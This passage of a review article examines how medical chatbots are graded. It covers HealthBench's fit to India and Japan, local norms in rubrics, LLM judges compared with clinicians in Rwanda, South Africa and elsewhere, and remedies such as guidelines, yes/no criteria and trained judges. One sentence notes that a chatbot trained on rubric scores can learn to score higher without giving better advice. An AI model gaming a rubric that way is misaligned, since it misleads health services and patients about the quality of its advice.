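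Another user wrote that her period was almost two weeks late. Myna Bolo listed stress, weight changes, diet and exercise as possible causes, then pregnancy, and advised her to consider a test "if there's a chance". The criterion required the answer to name pregnancy and give specific next steps, such as taking a test if sexually active. The answer lost the points because it did not state the condition "if sexually active". Dey and colleagues defend the softer wording because sex before marriage is taboo in India.

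The answer arguably met the criterion as written. It named pregnancy and suggested a test, and under HealthBench's grading instructions an answer need not include every example after "such as". The error in this case may have come from the judge rather than the rubric.

Even so, Myna Bolo gave too little weight to pregnancy, the most likely serious explanation. It listed pregnancy last and told the user not to worry too much. A chatbot can raise the possibility clearly and tactfully, without assuming anything about her sex life, by saying, "A home test can rule out pregnancy, and you can do it in private."

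Dey and colleagues briefly mention a case that local norms explain even less well. When a user asked for the official US guidelines on preventing HIV after a needlestick, Myna Bolo recommended a doctor's appointment. The researchers point out that they designed it for the community, not for health workers. But the preventive drugs have to be started within 72 hours, so a safe answer in any country would tell the user to get help at once.

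The study shows that HealthBench can penalise an answer that is good for Indian users, but not how often this happens. Dey and colleagues report no average score and don't count how many answers lost points because of foreign norms. Some answers lost points for being short, because many criteria required long explanations. The researchers' earlier work, though, found that users prefer brief next steps and warnings. The two reviewers who analysed the answers were co-authors, and the paper gives no agreement statistics for them. Three of the seven authors were affiliated with the foundation that developed the chatbot.

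### How much of HealthBench fits Japan?

Two Japanese studies provide counts. In the earlier one, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) machine-translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each conversation and its criteria suited Japan.

| Gemini's verdict | Conversations | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable as they stand | 4,106 | 1,956 |
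| Suitable with adjustments | 716 | 2,855 |
| Unsuitable | 133 | 189 |

By this count, most of the questions suit Japan, but about 61% of the criteria need changes. However, the criteria column adds up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so Gemini seems to have judged each conversation's list of criteria as a whole. A list might therefore count as needing changes because of a single foreign telephone number, even if every other criterion fitted.

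No physician checked Gemini's verdicts, and some of the paper's examples are doubtful. Gemini called one rubric unsuitable for accepting short-term use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, without a dermatologist's supervision, because the drug needs a prescription in Japan. Clobetasol needs one in the United States too, so if the advice is unsafe, it is probably unsafe in both countries.

In another example, a chatbot recommended fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) to a patient with diabetes. The grader failed the answer partly because it left out foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. But the criterion also required advice to eat more protein to feel full, which the answer did not give, so it would have failed even if the criterion had listed only Japanese foods.

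The 2026 study, which some of the same researchers did with the Japanese company Ubie, is smaller but more reliable because physicians decided on each criterion. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted an adapted version of each one. A specialist then accepted, rewrote or deleted it, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The final set has 1,022 criteria for 79 consultations.

Of these, 335 (33%) contain changes specific to Japan and 240 are unchanged from the machine translation. Most of the rest have new wording, corrections or a mixture of changes. The researchers chose consultations partly by how much adaptation they seemed to need, so the 33% is not an estimate for HealthBench as a whole.

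One foreign detail can change an answer's score considerably, as in a consultation about chest pain originally written in Brazilian Portuguese. The translated scoring list gave 9 points for Brazilian emergency numbers and took points away for not suggesting aspirin. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. Its answer scored 0.51 on the translated list and 0.84 on the Japanese one. Eighteen models each answered the question three times, and none of the 54 answers earned the 9 points on the translated list, while 48 earned them on the Japanese list.

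Hisada and colleagues also measured the effect by grading the same answers with both lists of criteria, across 44 consultations whose conversations needed no changes. The judge changed 7.3% of its verdicts on criteria worded the same in both lists, which is the noise from grading twice. It changed 25.5% of its verdicts on criteria adapted to Japan.

Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed. The two lists ordered only about 14 of the 153 pairs among the 18 models differently. The average score rose by just 0.027, partly because losses on some criteria offset gains on others. The strongest commercial models gained more, about 0.07 to 0.08, so the translated list had underrated them most.

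A translated rubric may therefore be good enough for choosing between two very different models, but much less suitable for finding unsafe answers or training a chatbot. A model trained with the translated chest-pain list would earn points for giving Brazilian emergency numbers to patients in Japan.

Replacing foreign names with local ones is not enough to adapt a grading criterion to another country. In one HealthBench case about a cough syrup, a criterion penalised a false statement about the ingredients. The Japanese product has different ingredients, so replacing only the name would have made the criterion penalise a true statement. Reviewers also found five criteria that looked Japanese but still rested on foreign assumptions. One named a Japanese institution for a service that does not exist in Japan.

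The researchers budgeted an hour of physician time per consultation and paid about 860,000 yen for the physicians' work on 80 consultations. At the same rate, adapting all 5,000 would take 5,000 hours and cost about 54 million yen, and someone would have to update the criteria whenever the guidelines changed.

The reviewers flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from HealthBench itself and had nothing to do with Japan. For example, a breastfeeding woman taking sertraline for postpartum depression asked how to feel less groggy. The scoring list for her question gave 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose, but subtracted 10 for suggesting that she do so without first consulting her psychiatrist. The physicians changed the +7 to −10. A low score outside the United States may therefore reflect a faulty scoring list rather than a difference in local norms.

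### Would guidelines be a better standard than expert opinion?

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that such problems come partly from how OpenAI built HealthBench. Its criteria record individual physicians' opinions, which may include personal habits and regional biases. The researchers think this does most harm in poorer countries, where HealthBench's guidelines often don't match local ones and its coverage of neglected tropical diseases is sparse.

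The paper proposes linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence. It would measure that strength with GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. A "contextual override" would let local circumstances change the rule. The abstract reports no test of these ideas.

Links to guidelines would make criteria easier to check and update. A reviewer could see that a blood pressure criterion came from an American guideline and replace it with the Japanese one. But graded evidence can't supply an ambulance number, the price of an IUD or the law on breastfeeding, and these details caused several of the clearest mismatches in India and Japan. Clinicians also often have good reasons to depart from a guideline, for example when a patient has several diseases.

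Another approach is to write a new test for each country. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Zhai et al., 2026) does this for China, with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. At least two licensed physicians worked on every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of them against Chinese and international guidelines. This should keep most foreign norms out of the rubric. But the researchers used grading data from HealthBench to train a small judge model for the test, so some foreign norms could still enter through the judge.

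### When a high score hides a local problem

Myna Bolo received low scores for some answers that suited its users. A chatbot can also score well when its answers don't suit the people using it. *Care Is Not a Style Transfer Task* describes a Spanish-language chatbot that supports people with tuberculosis. Expert evaluators rated it highly on conventional dimensions, which usually include accuracy, safety, helpfulness, language quality and trustworthiness.

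Their written comments were less favourable. The chatbot gave advice before exploring the patient's situation, read too much distress into messages and used language that patients might not understand. Some of its guidance was impractical. The chatbot also risked blurring the line between automated support and human care.

The abstract gives no figures, so we don't know how common these faults were. But the human experts who did the evaluation noted the problems in their comments, and their scores didn't reflect them. A developer who calibrated an LLM judge on those scores would teach it to overlook the same problems. For example, the chatbot might tell a patient who shares one room with five relatives to sleep in a separate bedroom. The advice is medically sound, so it may score well for accuracy and safety, but she can't follow it. A criterion such as "asks about the patient's home before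 recommending isolation" would detect the fault.

### When should a local norm prevail?

Some local norms are unsafe. To decide whether a rubric should follow a particular norm, its writers can imagine a careful doctor who moves to the country and learns everything about its hospitals, prices, laws and diseases. The rubric should follow the norm if it would change her advice.

| Local difference | Example | What the rubric should do |
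|---|---|---|
| Supply, prices and services | Free IUDs in government hospitals | Require the local facts |
| Law | Which drugs need a prescription | Require the local law, plus any urgent warning |
| Disease patterns | Malaria as a cause of fever | Use local risks |
| Guidelines that interpret the same evidence differently | The threshold for hypertension | Follow the local guideline, or accept either if the country is unknown |
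| Customs that do not affect safety | A shawl for privacy while breastfeeding | Accept the custom without requiring it |
| Practices that evidence contradicts | Antibiotics for a cold | Penalise the practice and reward an explanation |

Disease patterns change the right advice because they change the probability of danger in the earlier escalation formula. Suppose a fever has a 20% chance of being malaria in a Nigerian village and a 0.01% chance in a German town. If a malaria test is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 1%, only the Nigerian patient needs one, unless the German patient has been travelling. The right advice also depends on distance and cost, as in the earlier example of a faraway hospital, but not on the popularity of an ineffective treatment.

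In a harder case, *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates culturally adapted advice with two chatbot answers about malaria in Nigeria. One is medically accurate but generic, and the other mentions bitter leaf, a widely used herbal remedy. The answers are illustrations rather than test results, and the study tested medical models, not judges.

Mentioning bitter leaf could help, because a patient who already takes it may listen to advice that acknowledges it. Recommending it in place of antimalarial drugs would be dangerous, since malaria can kill within days. The World Health Organization recommends drug combinations based on artemisinin for the most dangerous form of malaria. A good criterion for Nigeria could therefore give points for acknowledging the remedy and subtract them if the answer presents it as a substitute for testing and treatment.

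The study's bias score would not make this distinction, because it counts a model as biased whenever the model gives a conventional treatment at least as high a probability as a herbal one. The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by including only remedies with published results and safety comparable to an established treatment. But their data include bitter leaf as a remedy for malaria, so a model that preferred a standard antimalarial would count as biased.

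Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied norms that clearly conflict with the evidence. They showed chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache to adults in Bangalore. One chatbot followed medical guidelines, while another followed common local practice and recommended antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

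Of the first 100 participants, 54% preferred the chatbot that overprescribed, which is too close to half to show a real preference. The figure was 72% among people with no more than a school education and 36% among graduates. One participant said their doctor always gave antibiotics for fever.

The researchers then added a sentence about the local practice to the guideline-based advice. For the toddler, they added that antidiarrhoeal medicine can stop diarrhoea quickly but is not recommended for children under two. In a new group of 100 people, 85% preferred this version. All the participants came from one campus and only said which advice they would accept, so the study doesn't show what patients would do. It does suggest that a chatbot can respect people's expectations without following an unsafe custom, and a rubric could give points for doing so.

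Local raters can't settle every question. Raghunath and colleagues cite a survey in which up to 88% of Indian doctors said they had prescribed antibiotics for viral infections. An LLM judge that always agreed with such doctors might approve antibiotics for a cold. Local clinicians can best say what a government hospital charges or which drugs a pharmacy stocks, but a health service should check their views on treatment against the evidence before adding them to a rubric.

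## How did LLM judges compare with local clinicians in Rwanda?

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how five LLM judges and six Rwandan clinicians graded the same answers to health workers' questions. The best judge matched the clinicians' average scores on four of eleven criteria, and no judge reported the demographic bias that the clinicians saw in some answers. The researchers used off-the-shelf judges from 2025 and did not refine their prompt or add Rwandan guidelines to it, so a judge tailored to a Rwandan health service might do better.

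### How the study worked

Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) had collected the questions and answers for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which compared chatbots with clinicians. They asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda, based on the patients they typically see. Many were about malaria or the care of mothers and newborns. Five LLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Meditron-70B) and a local doctor or nurse answered each question. The questions and answers were available in English and Kinyarwanda, except that Meditron could not write usable Kinyarwanda.

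The researchers drew 524 questions at random, 416 for grading in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. The graders were general practitioners from Butaro District Hospital with three to five years' experience, working in two groups of three. In each group, two clinicians independently scored all the answers to a question from 1 to 5 on every criterion. When their scores differed by more than one point, the third clinician led a discussion of the answer. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the clinicians could not resolve their disagreements, leaving 506 questions and about 3,000 answers.

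The eleven criteria covered medical consensus, comprehension of the question, knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant content, omissions, the severity and likelihood of harm, clarity, understanding of local context, and demographic bias. A high score was good on every criterion.

The judges were Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, and two models with public weights, Google's MedGemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each received the full rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to let an answer's length or phrasing affect the grade.

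### What counted as matching the clinicians

Williams and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each judge's average score on each criterion. For each average, the model gave a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each possible value is given the data. They classed a judge as equivalent to the clinicians if at least 95% of its posterior lay within 0.2 points of the clinicians' score, lenient if at least 95% lay above that range, and harsh if at least 95% lay below it. Any other result was inconclusive.

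Suppose the clinicians average 4.3 for clarity. A judge is equivalent to them if its plausible averages run from 4.2 to 4.4, and lenient if they run from 4.6 to 4.8. The result is inconclusive if they run from 4.4 to 4.6.

This test compares averages, so a judge can pass it even if its scores for individual answers differ from the clinicians' scores. If the clinicians score two answers 5 and 3 and the judge scores them 3 and 5, both average 4, but the judge ranks the answers in the opposite order.

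Agreement on individual answers was low. The average weighted kappa between a judge and a clinician was 0.22, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The clinicians had already discussed their larger differences, so their agreement before discussion was probably lower than 0.32. We can't tell how much lower, because nobody recorded the original scores.

Whether the judges agreed with one another more than the clinicians did depends on the measure. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated for each group as a whole, was slightly higher for the clinicians (0.55) than for the judges (0.50), largely because Gemini's scores differed from those of the other judges.

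### Results by judge

| Judge | Criteria matched, of 11 | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close to the clinicians |
| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh (on 8 criteria) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Lenient (on 8 criteria) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient |

The figure for GPT-5 comes from the paper's results section. The discussion section says that GPT-5 matched only one criterion, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

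The judges differed greatly in strictness. The study's odds ratios imply that if clinicians had a 50% chance of giving an answer full marks, Gemini would do so about 85% of the time, Claude 47% and GPT-5 25%. A health service that required a minimum score could therefore approve or reject the same chatbot depending on which judge it used. Even Claude did not count as equivalent to the clinicians across all the criteria combined, because the plausible range for its odds ratio (0.71 to 1.08) extended below the equivalence limit of 0.8.

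The researchers also combined the judges into juries. A jury that weighted all five equally matched the clinicians on only one criterion. The best jury gave Claude a weight of 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16, and it matched them on five, one more than Claude alone. Even that small gain may be overstated, because the researchers fitted the weights to the same clinician averages they used to test the jury. Weighting can't remove an error that all the judges share.

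These results are much less favourable than HealthBench's, where the grader only had to mark specific criteria as met or not met.

### Why did the judges miss demographic bias but not local context?

The demographic bias criterion measured how well an answer avoided bias based on characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or income. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians gave some answers lower scores. No judge or jury was equivalent to the clinicians on this criterion.

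The LLM judges did not fail in the same way on "understanding of local context", which asked whether an answer took account of Rwanda's regional and cultural conditions and its limited resources. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they can't assess anything that depends on local knowledge. A judge might notice the local context problem in an answer that recommends a scan unavailable at the nearest clinic, but miss the bias in one that assumes a poor patient won't finish her tablets.

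Human graders, like LLMs, can give near-perfect scores for avoiding demographic bias, which weakens the evidence for Williams and colleagues' conclusion that LLMs can't recognise this bias in the answers they grade. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), six Kenyan family physicians graded answers on a similar set of eleven criteria. For avoiding demographic bias, they gave clinicians' answers an average of 4.86 out of 5 and LLMs' answers 4.91 to 4.94.

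The Kenyan physicians graded different answers, mostly from newer models, so there may have been less bias to find. The Rwandan clinicians may have noticed real bias that the judges missed, or they may have understood the criterion more broadly. Researchers could find out by adding a clearly biased sentence to some answers, such as advice that only patients who can pay should be sent to hospital, and checking whether the judges' scores fall.

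Judges and clinicians also differed on irrelevant content, where every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient. The judges were not as lenient about omissions. This is compatible with the Johns Hopkins study, in which judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones, because a judge can give the right average score for omissions without identifying the answers that have them.

### Who favoured long answers, and who favoured human ones?

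All the graders tended to give longer answers higher scores, but this tendency was much stronger in three of the judges than in the clinicians. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that a grader was more likely to give a higher score when an answer was one standard deviation longer. The last column shows the effect of that extra length on an answer that had an even chance of full marks at its original length.

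| Grader | Odds ratio | Chance of full marks for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% |

Claude preferred longer answers much more strongly than the clinicians who graded the same answers. Some preference is reasonable if the longer answers were more complete, as Williams and colleagues suggest they may have been. Claude's average score can be close to the clinicians' even if it scores long answers too high and short ones too low. GPT-5 treated length as the clinicians did but was too harsh overall.

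The study found that the clinicians tended to score answers by other humans more highly, with an odds ratio of 2.65. Three of the LLM judges showed weaker preferences for their own model families, with odds ratios of 1.66 for Gemini, 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.05 for GPT-OSS, while MedGemma scored its own family lower (0.79). If the clinicians were too generous to human answers, some of their disagreement with the judges was their own error. The same hospital director had recruited both the graders and the general practitioners who wrote some of the answers, so the two groups may have shared habits that an outsider would have marked down.

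The figure of 2.65 is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which the same panel scored every LLM above the local clinicians. Rutunda and colleagues report that Gemini 2 Flash scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. Both results could be true if the odds ratio measures the panel's preference relative to the LLM judges'. In that case, the panel scored human answers below the chatbots', but by a smaller margin than the LLM judges did. Williams and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

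### From English to Kinyarwanda

The researchers measured the gap between each judge's average scores and the clinicians' in each language. The table shows how much that gap changed from English to Kinyarwanda.

| Judge | Change in distance from clinicians | Direction of the judge's shift |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | +0.24 points | More lenient |
| GPT-5 | +0.12 | Harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.10 | More lenient |
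| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.05 | Harsher |
| GPT-OSS | −0.13 | Harsher |

Gemini's change is uncertain, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.26. GPT-OSS came closer to the clinicians, probably because it had been too lenient in English. The three juries changed by between about zero and 0.06 points, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero.

According to the preprint abstract of *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, performance "deteriorated substantially" in Kinyarwanda. The published abstract reports only that it fell, which fits the numbers better, since four of the five changes were under 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The clinicians also graded different questions in each language, with only about 100 in Kinyarwanda, so part of each change may come from the questions. Because the measure uses averages, it doesn't show whether judges missed dangerous answers more often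 in Kinyarwanda.

### Do judges grade more generously in low-resource languages?

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges tended to give higher scores in lower-resource languages, which have less text available for training models. The judges scored the same general, non-medical content in 23 languages, and scores differed between languages by about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom. The models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but this did not explain the whole effect.

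Such a shift can be hard to detect. One of the scoring models that Zhou and colleagues tested picked the better of two answers 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A health service that used a single pass mark could let through more unsafe answers in one language than in another.

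The Rwandan results only partly fit this pattern, because two judges became more lenient in Kinyarwanda and three became harsher. A judge can also be relatively lenient in a low-resource language but still stricter than its speakers. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring, GPT-5.2 mostly gave answers in ten African languages lower scores than native speakers did.

Few studies have tested LLM judges on medical answers in these languages. *HealMed* (2026) compared a judge's scores with experts' scores on 45 medical answers in each of three languages.

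| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Scores within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% |

The judge agreed most closely with the experts in Thai, which *HealMed* classes as the lowest-resource language of the three. But the judge's average score was nearly the same in every language, while the experts' averages varied widely. The Thai experts may have been stricter than the Japanese ones, and the judge may have understood Thai no better than the other languages.

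*HealMed* also used the judge in Swahili and Zulu, where the chatbots' average scores were 0.94 and 1.26 points lower than in English. No expert checked the judge's scores there. The chatbots probably did perform worse in these languages, since they also did worse on multiple-choice questions, but part of the drop could come from the judge.

Scores are also hard to compare across languages when the graders differ. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded answers to 30 HealthBench conversations in English, while medical experts graded answers to the same conversations in five other languages, including Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English and 0.68 in Swahili, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 and 0.66. Chatbots rarely give better medical advice in Swahili than in English, so a likelier explanation is that GPT-5.5 graded more harshly than the experts.

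Judges may also have more trouble with some subjects than others. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges comparing two answers did worse in Asian and African languages than in European ones, particularly on cultural and social subjects. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The judges' scores fell within a narrow range, while human raters' scores varied more and depended more on completeness and small factual differences. The raters were 15 native speakers who use chatbots, not clinicians, so their scores are better evidence of whether the answers suit users than of whether the answers are medically safe.

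The Rwandan study is unusual because it checked its judges against clinicians in an African language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges for various tasks. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. The only sub-Saharan African languages in any of the papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

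### What did the grading cost?

Williams and colleagues put the clinicians' fee at $9.17 per answer. Claude, the most expensive LLM judge, cost about $0.12, or 75 times less. For all the LLM judges, grading in Kinyarwanda cost 4% to 11% more than in English.

The cost ratio of 75 may be wrong. Rutunda and colleagues say that clinicians received $9.17 per "question–answer pair", a term they use for a question together with all its answers. If the fee covered six answers, a clinician's rating cost about $1.53, or about 13 times as much as Claude's. But two clinicians scored every answer and a third supervised, so the full human cost per answer was higher than one person's fee.

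Human grading would be too expensive on a national scale. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the clinicians' fee. That implies about 14 million answers, which Claude could grade for about $1.7 million. A chatbot answer in Kinyarwanda cost $0.0044 on average, so grading an answer with Claude would cost almost 28 times as much as producing it. Prices have changed since 2025, but a health service might still want its judge to grade only a sample.

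### Would better-equipped judges have done better?

The clinicians used their knowledge of Rwandan healthcare when grading, while the judges had only the rubric, four scored examples and whatever they had learned in training. Williams and colleagues say that giving the judges Rwandan guidelines, information about local diseases or more detailed examples might have narrowed the gap.

A South African study suggests that extra information can help LLM judges. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 grade diagnoses of patients in public hospitals. Each model could see the diagnosis and reasoning of a panel of two specialists. The jury gave lower scores than the panel, but after the researchers adjusted the jury's scores to the panel's scale, it matched or beat a second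 panel of specialists on every measure of agreement.

The jury also made few serious errors. Of the diagnoses that the first panel considered dangerous, the jury rated 4.2% at least three points safer than the panel had. The second panel did so for 16.7%, but that figure is based on very few cases because the second panel graded only 30 diagnoses in all.

The South African judges had an easier task because they could compare each diagnosis with an expert reference. A judge monitoring a chatbot for health workers would not have a specialist's answer to every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro was lenient in Rwanda but strict in South Africa, so a health service can't assume that a correction worked out for one task or group of clinicians will suit another.

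Williams and colleagues plan to test LLM judges that discuss their scores with one another, as the clinicians did. PATH, the global health organisation where several of the researchers work, does not appear to have published such a test by early December 2026. PATH has used human experts to make a more consequential judgement, whether a patient's treatment had failed. They did this in a trial of LLM assistance at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

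## Can better prompts, rubrics or panels of judges close the gap?

Clearer instructions and narrower criteria have brought LLM judges into closer agreement with clinicians in several studies, but each remedy helps with only some of the failures described so far. Panels of judges have helped less than their size suggests. When a developer uses rubric scores to train a chatbot, the chatbot can also learn to score higher without giving better advice.

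| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Examples graded by clinicians | Differences in how judge and clinicians use the scale | Dangers unlike those in the examples |
| Written grading guidelines | Wrong priorities, such as marking down a needed referral | Facts the judge doesn't know |
| Yes/no criteria for each case | Vague standards, and omissions the author foresaw | Omissions nobody foresaw |
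| Retrieved local guidelines | Foreign or outdated norms | Criteria that themselves demand a foreign norm |
| Training the judge | Poor grading by small models | Blind spots of the model that supplied the training data |
| Juries | Random differences between judges | Errors the judges share |

### Examples and grading guidelines

An early study of prompt changes, *Towards Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Medical Q&A Evaluation* (Krolik, Mahal and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4o to judge answers to 94 questions about the records of six patients. Each question came with a reference answer and an answer from a system built by Suki AI. GPT-4o scored the system's answers from 0 to 3 on six qualities. The table shows how far, on average, its scores were from the medical team's.

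| Quality | First prompt | With 10 examples | With examples and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 1.46 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| Invented content | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All six qualities | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The examples included the medical team's reasons for each score, and the guidelines told the judge which information mattered most. Completeness improved least and ended with the largest error of the six, which fits the trouble judges have with omissions.

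The final figure of 0.62 may be optimistic. The researchers wrote the guidelines after reviewing the judge's mistakes, and they don't report testing the final prompt on new questions. They also had only one human reviewer.

The asthma case mentioned earlier, in which the judge caught an error that the medical team had missed, comes from this study. The system was asked whether a patient had received treatment for asthma, and it included benzonatate, a cough suppressant, in its list of medicines. The medical team gave the answer full marks on all six qualities, while the judge took off points and named the drug. But the answer also left out several medicines in the reference answer, including Spiriva and methylprednisolone. The judge didn't mention these omissions in its explanation, although its prompt included the full list.

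A study of 859 online counselling sessions, described by Genovese and colleagues, provides better evidence for guidelines. Detailed scoring guidelines raised the judges' average correlation with human raters by about 24%. Adding a point to every score would not change the correlation, so the guidelines must have helped the judges tell better sessions from worse ones.

Giving judges examples has been less dependable. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, examples made GPT-4o worse at grading summaries of patient records. In the Johns Hopkins study of omissions, examples mostly made judges flag more answers of every kind.

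### Many small questions instead of one large one

"Precise Boolean" rubrics replace a rating scale with a larger number of yes/no questions. For example, a judge might decide whether an answer mentions a patient's blood sugar and whether it mentions her cholesterol, instead of rating from 1 to 5 how well it uses her test results. Mallinar, Heydari and colleagues at Google present the method in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (2026), which covers diabetes, heart disease and obesity. An adaptive version keeps only the questions relevant to each case. Raters agreed with one another more when they used this version than when they used rating scales, and they took about half as long.

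Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *RubricsTree* that this framework checks only whether an answer covers the user's data. Their own system, also from Google, extends yes/no criteria to medical knowledge, communication and safety. A panel led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real user queries and wrote more than 100 criteria, arranged as a tree. For each new query, an LLM works down the tree to select the relevant criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or not.

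Zhang and colleagues compared *RubricsTree* with an older Google method that scores answers against general principles. *RubricsTree* agreed much more closely with a separate panel of six experts (kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431). However, only one of the six was an experienced physician, and the researchers say that other languages and care settings would need new work by experts.

They also damaged the information given to the health assistant and checked whether its new answer scored lower than the original. The ranges cover four types of query.

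| Change to the assistant's information | Lower score with *RubricsTree* | Lower score with the older method |
|---|---|---|
| False health data | 97% to 100% | 49% to 58% |
| Necessary health data removed | 67% to 89% | 23% to 36% |
| Care instructions and safety guidance removed | 63% to 76% | 40% to 69% |

Even with more than 100 criteria, the judge detected false information more reliably than missing information. The LLM that selects the criteria can also leave out a rare one that matters for safety. Each branch of the tree divides its weight equally, so a criterion about emergencies counts no more than the others in the same branch.

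### Retrieved guidelines and trained judges

An LLM judge can't apply a local norm it has no information about. Retrieval can supply that information by searching a set of documents and adding relevant passages to the prompt. The best-measured medical example in Genovese and colleagues' review is VeriFact, which checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. Its judgments matched those of clinicians on 92.7% of sentences, and it did better when it retrieved more facts.

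The same method can supply a national guideline, as in an Indian health service covered later. It might also help the judge catch omissions. For example, a search for "itching at 34 weeks" could return a guideline on cholestasis, which the judge might not have checked for otherwise.

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, introduced a method called MedVAL that needs no physician ratings for training:

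1. GPT-4o produces a medical text, such as a summary of a scan report, and a second version with errors of a chosen severity.
2. GPT-4o then grades both versions.
3. The researchers keep the pairs whose grades match the intended severity.
4. Another model learns to grade from those pairs.

To test the results, 12 physicians graded 840 texts from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk), with 3 and 4 counting as unsafe. For the five trained models, the average F1 on the safe/unsafe decision rose from 66% to 83%. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that had caught only 9% of the unsafe texts before training. The average for the other four rose from 79% to 83%.

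Training models to grade seems to have helped more than general medical training. On the four risk levels, Google's medical model MedGemma 27B had an F1 of 48%, barely above the 46% of the general model Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, rose from 43% to 53% after MedVAL training.

The test provides less evidence about health chatbots, because only one of its six tasks, answering questions about medicines, resembles a chatbot's work. Invented claims made up 46% of the errors that physicians found and missing claims 14%, so a judge could score well while overlooking many omissions. A model trained on GPT-4o's grades may also repeat GPT-4o's grading mistakes.

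Aali and colleagues found that GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single physician, but the comparison used only 90 texts and allowed a margin of five F1 points. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that only 6 of the 49 studies they examined had adapted the judge to medicine, and some of those had done so only through the prompt.

### Is the judge better, or only stricter?

A new prompt can make a judge flag a larger share of unsafe answers, either by helping it tell unsafe answers from safe ones or merely by making it more likely to flag any answer.

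Developers can separate the two by asking the judge for a graded score, such as danger from 0 to 10, and choosing the threshold themselves. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends this because two judges compared at their default settings may differ only in their thresholds. In this invented example, clinicians have rated 100 answers unsafe and 900 safe.

| Judge | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged |
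|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, cut-off 7 | 50 | 45 |
| Old prompt, cut-off 4 | 80 | 225 |
| New prompt A | 80 | 225 |
| New prompt B | 80 | 90 |

Both new prompts raise sensitivity to 80%, from 50% with the old prompt at its usual cut-off of 7. Prompt A does no better than the old prompt would with a lower cut-off. Lowering the cut-off may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't require a new prompt. Prompt B catches as many unsafe answers as prompt A with 135 fewer false alarms, so it is better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

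Aali and colleagues' results include both kinds of change.

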